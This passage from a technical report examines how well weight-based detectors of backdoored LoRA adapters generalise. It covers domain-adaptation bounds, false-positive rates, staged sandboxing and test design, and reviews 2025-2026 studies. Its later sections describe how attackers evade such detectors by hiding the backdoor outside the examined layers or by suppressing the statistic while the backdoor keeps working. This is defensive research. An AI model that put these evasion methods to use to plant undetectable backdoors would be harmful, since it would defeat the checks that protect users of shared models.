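Here *e*_old(*h*) and *e*_new(*h*) are the shares of old and new systems that the detector *h* misclassifies, *d* measures how much the two populations differ, and *λ* is the error of the best single rule for both. Both *d* and *λ* depend on the set of rules the designer considers, such as all thresholds on one score.

Two rules from the set may disagree more often on old systems than on new ones, or less often. *d* is twice the largest such difference across all pairs of rules. *λ* is the smallest total any single rule gets when its error on old systems is added to its error on new ones.

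The proof compares the detector with *h*\*, the rule that achieves this smallest total:

1. On new systems, the detector's error is at most the error of *h*\* plus the share of systems on which the two disagree.
2. By the definition of *d*, that share is at most ½*d* larger than the share of old systems on which they disagree.
3. The two can disagree on an old system only if one of them is wrong, so that share is at most the sum of their errors there.

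Adding these up gives the bound, because the errors of *h*\* on old and new systems together make *λ*.

Suppose half the adapters in each population are harmful and the detector flags scores above 1.5. For the old base model, harmless adapters score 1 and harmful ones score 2, so the detector makes no errors. For a new base model, the scores are 3 and 4, so it flags everything and is wrong half the time. Thresholds of 0 and 2.5 give opposite results for every old adapter and the same result for every new one, which makes *d* equal to 2. For the best single threshold, the error rates on the two populations add up to 0.5. The bound is therefore 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

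If the operator first subtracts the average score of harmless adapters for the same base model, both populations have scores of 0 and 1. Then *d* and *λ* fall to zero, and one threshold works for both populations. This correction requires some harmless adapters for the new base model, but no harmful ones.

Suppose instead that the new base model reverses the scores, so that harmless adapters score 2 and harmful ones score 1. The two populations contain the same mix of scores, so *d* is zero, but *λ* is 1 and the detector is always wrong. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that, in general, a useful bound has to cover differences in the labelling rule as well as in the inputs. PEFTGuard's reversed ranking of AdaLoRA adapters is a real example of a change in the labelling rule.

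#### What the terms mean for weights

For a detector that reads weights, *e*_old is its error on unseen models built the same way as its training examples. The difference *d* grows when the new models differ from the training examples in architecture, adapter rank or training procedure. *λ* grows when backdoors leave a different trace in the new models, or one too weak for any rule in the set to detect.

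Both problems appear in Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, which moves from a 1.5B model to a 7B one. The threshold for the spread of norms on the smaller model was 105.2 millionths. The highest value among the 7B adapters was 64.2 millionths, so this threshold would have missed all 19 poisoned ones. A new threshold would correct this difference between the populations. But even a threshold just high enough to clear all four clean 7B adapters would have caught only 8 of the 19 poisoned ones. No choice of threshold could fix that, so *λ* was large as well.

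A more flexible set of rules can reduce *λ*, because it is more likely to contain one rule that suits both models. It can also increase *d*, because it contains more pairs of rules that might disagree.

Training a classifier to tell old systems from new ones gives an estimate of *d*, the difference between the two populations, without requiring anyone to know which systems are harmful. If the classifier mislabels 10% of each population, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. The bound itself requires a slightly richer classifier, built from disagreements between pairs of rules. Adapters for different base models are probably easy to tell apart. Using features averaged over each adapter's matrices, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.32 between adapters for the same base model and −0.15 between adapters for different ones. That suggests *d* is close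 to its maximum of 2, so the bound would guarantee nothing across base models. A detector might still work there, because the bound is only an upper limit on its error.

Estimating *d* from samples also adds a term to the bound:

4√([2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/*δ*)]/*m*)

Here *v* is the VC dimension of the set of rules, *m* is the number of systems sampled from each population, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. A logistic regression with 20 features has a VC dimension of 21. With 100 adapters from each population and a *δ* of 5%, the extra term is about 6. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about a million adapters from each population. The theorem is therefore better for explaining why a detector fails than for certifying that it will work. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) also calls the bound loose, because the bound ignores any attempt to adapt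 the detector to the new population.

One way to adapt a detector is to label a few of the new systems. Ben-David and colleagues minimise a weighted error, with weight *α* on new systems and 1 − *α* on old ones. This multiplies the penalty ½*d* + *λ* by 1 − *α*, so setting *α* to 0.75 cuts the penalty to a quarter. But the error estimate gets noisier, because most of the weight now falls on a small sample. For adapters, the sample may not need to be very large, since PEFTGuard reached 97% accuracy with 100 training examples.

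The theorem assumes that both populations stay fixed while the designer takes samples from them. An attacker who knows the detector can choose new systems that it misclassifies, so a small *d* last month does not guarantee that the detector will work on the attacker's next upload.

### Small tests and rare harms

A detector that raises no false alarms in a small test may still raise many in use. If its true false-positive rate is *p*, it passes *n* independent harmless items without a false alarm with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

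*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Harmless items tested, with no false alarms | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Lelle had four clean adapters for each Qwen model, so the perfect result on the 1.5B model is compatible with a detector that flags half of all clean adapters. Puertolas Merenciano's team tested 50 clean adapters for each base model, which is still compatible with a false-positive rate of about 6%. The three sets of 50 can't be pooled into one test of 150 because each base model had its own detector.

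These false-positive rates matter because harmful uploads are probably rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 adapters are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, it raises 9.5 correct alarms and 99.9 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. With a false-positive rate of 5.8%, only 1.6% are correct. For about half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate must be about 0.1%, and demonstrating that would take a test on about 3,000 harmless adapters with no false alarms.

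The formula also assumes that the test items are independent and represent those the detector will be used on. Results on fifty adapters trained by one team with one recipe may be weak evidence of how the detector will perform on adapters from thousands of strangers. Retraining the same design with several seeds adds less information than testing several designs.

### Running only the flagged items

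An operator can reduce false alarms by running every item that the static detector flags. For malware, Ngo and colleagues measured 0.195 seconds to check a file statically and 70.05 seconds to run it. At those speeds, checking a million files statically would take 2.3 machine-days. If the detector flagged 2% of them, running those would take another 16.2 machine-days. The total would be about 18.5 machine-days, compared with about 811 for running every file.

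Suppose 1,000 of the million files are harmful and the static detector catches 950 of them. The 20,000 flagged files then include 19,050 harmless ones, so fewer than 5% of the flags are correct. If the sandbox detects 80% of the harmful files it runs and wrongly labels 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, the final list has 760 harmful files and about 190 harmless ones, so about four fifths of the files on it are harmful.

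The drawback is that 240 harmful files get through. The sandbox ran 190 of them without detecting anything harmful. The other 50 never reached it, so a better sandbox could catch only some of the 190. The operator also won't learn from the 50 misses, because new labels come only from files that the static detector has already flagged as suspicious.

Running a random sample of the other 980,000 files would provide some labels, but slowly. A 1% sample takes about eight days to run and contains, on average, half a missed file. This sample could reveal that the static detector had started to miss a large share of malware, but if the detector missed only a few dozen files, the sample would probably include none of them.

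### A test that resembles use

A test should reproduce the ways in which new systems will differ from old ones. For a detector that reads weights, it would go as follows:

1. Fix the features, threshold and definition of success in writing before building the test models.
2. Hold out whole families of base models. If the method needs clean examples from each new family, report how many.
3. Hold out types of attack, varying the trigger, the response and the way the attacker plants the backdoor.
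4. Train clean and backdoored models with many seeds and several ordinary recipes, and hold out some of each.
5. Train the detector only on models from before a certain date and test it on later ones, as *TESSERACT* does for malware.
6. Let an attacker who knows the detector try to evade it, and measure how well the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities survive.
7. Include enough harmless models to support the claimed false-positive rate.

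Tests should also combine the held-out differences, because a real upload may have both a new base model and a new trigger. Four model families and four attacks make 16 combinations. For each combination, the tester trains the detector on the nine others that share neither its family nor its attack, then tests the detector on that combination.

TrojAI met part of this standard by having separate teams build the detectors and the test models. Reese and colleagues also asked how detectors respond to small changes in a model's weights, to weaknesses that nobody planted and to backdoors that work only some of the time.

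### Tests of weight-based detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have carried out parts of this test. Sun et al. (2025) tested their detector, PEFTGuard, on types of attack left out of its training data. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) wrote down a rule before testing it on new triggers, a new architecture and attackers who knew the rule.

| Study | What was new in the test | Result on the new items | Attacker who knew the detector |
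|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Type of attack | 50–95% accuracy after training on one attack, 90–95% after training on three | Evaded it, often with a weaker backdoor |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Random seeds | 100% accuracy | Not tested |
| Lelle | Larger base model, another model family | AUC of 0.65 and 0.56 for the spread of norms | Not tested |
| Khilar | Trigger phrases, architecture | A correct trigger token in 14 of 14 models | Evaded it with a fully working backdoor |

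All four studies built their own backdoored models or adapters. None of them shows how quickly a detector loses accuracy as real uploads change.

#### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method goes further than the other three, because it tries to name part of the trigger. The test models answered questions about capital cities. When a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first, a backdoored model agreed with whatever answer the user suggested, right or wrong. The method works in five steps:

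1. Subtract the weights of a trusted, clean fine-tuned model from the suspect's to get the difference Δ*W* in each matrix.
2. Run the trusted base model on each token in the vocabulary, after five neutral openings, to find the token's average internal representation *x* at each layer.
3. Multiply Δ*W* by *x* and measure the length of the result. A long result means that the two models differ greatly in how they respond to that token.
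4. Convert this length to a standard score by comparing it with differences between pairs of clean fine-tuned models.
5. Take each token's highest standard score in the early layers and output the top token made of at least three letters.

The method is static because it never runs the suspect model. The fourth step, which standardises each length against clean comparisons, is essential because two unrelated clean fine-tuned models gave raw lengths with a correlation of 0.78. Suppose "the" has a length of 5.0 and "ledger" has a length of 2.0. If "the" averages 4.8 in clean comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.4, its standard score is only 0.5. If "ledger" averages 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, its score is 10. This standardisation is similar to the correction Lelle suggests for the failure at 7B, which is to compare each adapter with clean adapters trained on the same base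 model with several seeds.

The 14 successes came from two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which differ considerably in design. Even if all 14 were independent, the true success rate could be as low as 81% at 95% confidence. The successes covered only six trigger phrases, each tried with two or three seeds. If seeds of the same phrase tend to succeed or fail together, the lower bound is closer to 61%. The attacks varied less than the phrases, because every backdoor produced the same kind of response.

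In a separate test of false alarms, Khilar's original statistic flagged two of six clean models trained with a different recipe. After Khilar adjusted the statistic for the overall size of each model's weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor. Six clean models are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 39%.

#### When hiding costs nothing

Khilar's rule worked against some attempts at evasion. It still identified a trigger token in 12 of 14 models when the attacker left the earliest layers unchanged. But it failed in all 16 models tested when the attacker kept the backdoor out of every layer the rule examines and disguised this. In one version of this attack, every backdoor still worked fully. An attacker also evaded the rule by training the model to suppress the statistic, without reducing the model's accuracy or the backdoor's reliability.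 That test used only two trigger phrases, with one training run at each of four settings.

Khilar also restored every weight the rule examines to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The rule therefore detects a side effect of the backdoor, which helps to explain why an attacker can evade the rule without damaging the backdoor itself. By contrast, Khilar cites work in which disguising a model's activations made it worse at writing database queries.

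Khilar also tried several rules for choosing which layers to examine. Every rule that relied on the size of the suspect model's weight changes failed against an attack that takes little effort, because the attacker controls those sizes. A fixed choice of layers avoids this weakness, but it lets the attacker put the backdoor in other layers.

In the eight models trained to suppress the statistic, the trigger token still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but the final step no longer ranked it first overall. Checking each part separately might recover the token, but would give an auditor more candidates to check. Khilar did not test this approach against an attacker who knew about it, or on models much larger than a billion weights.
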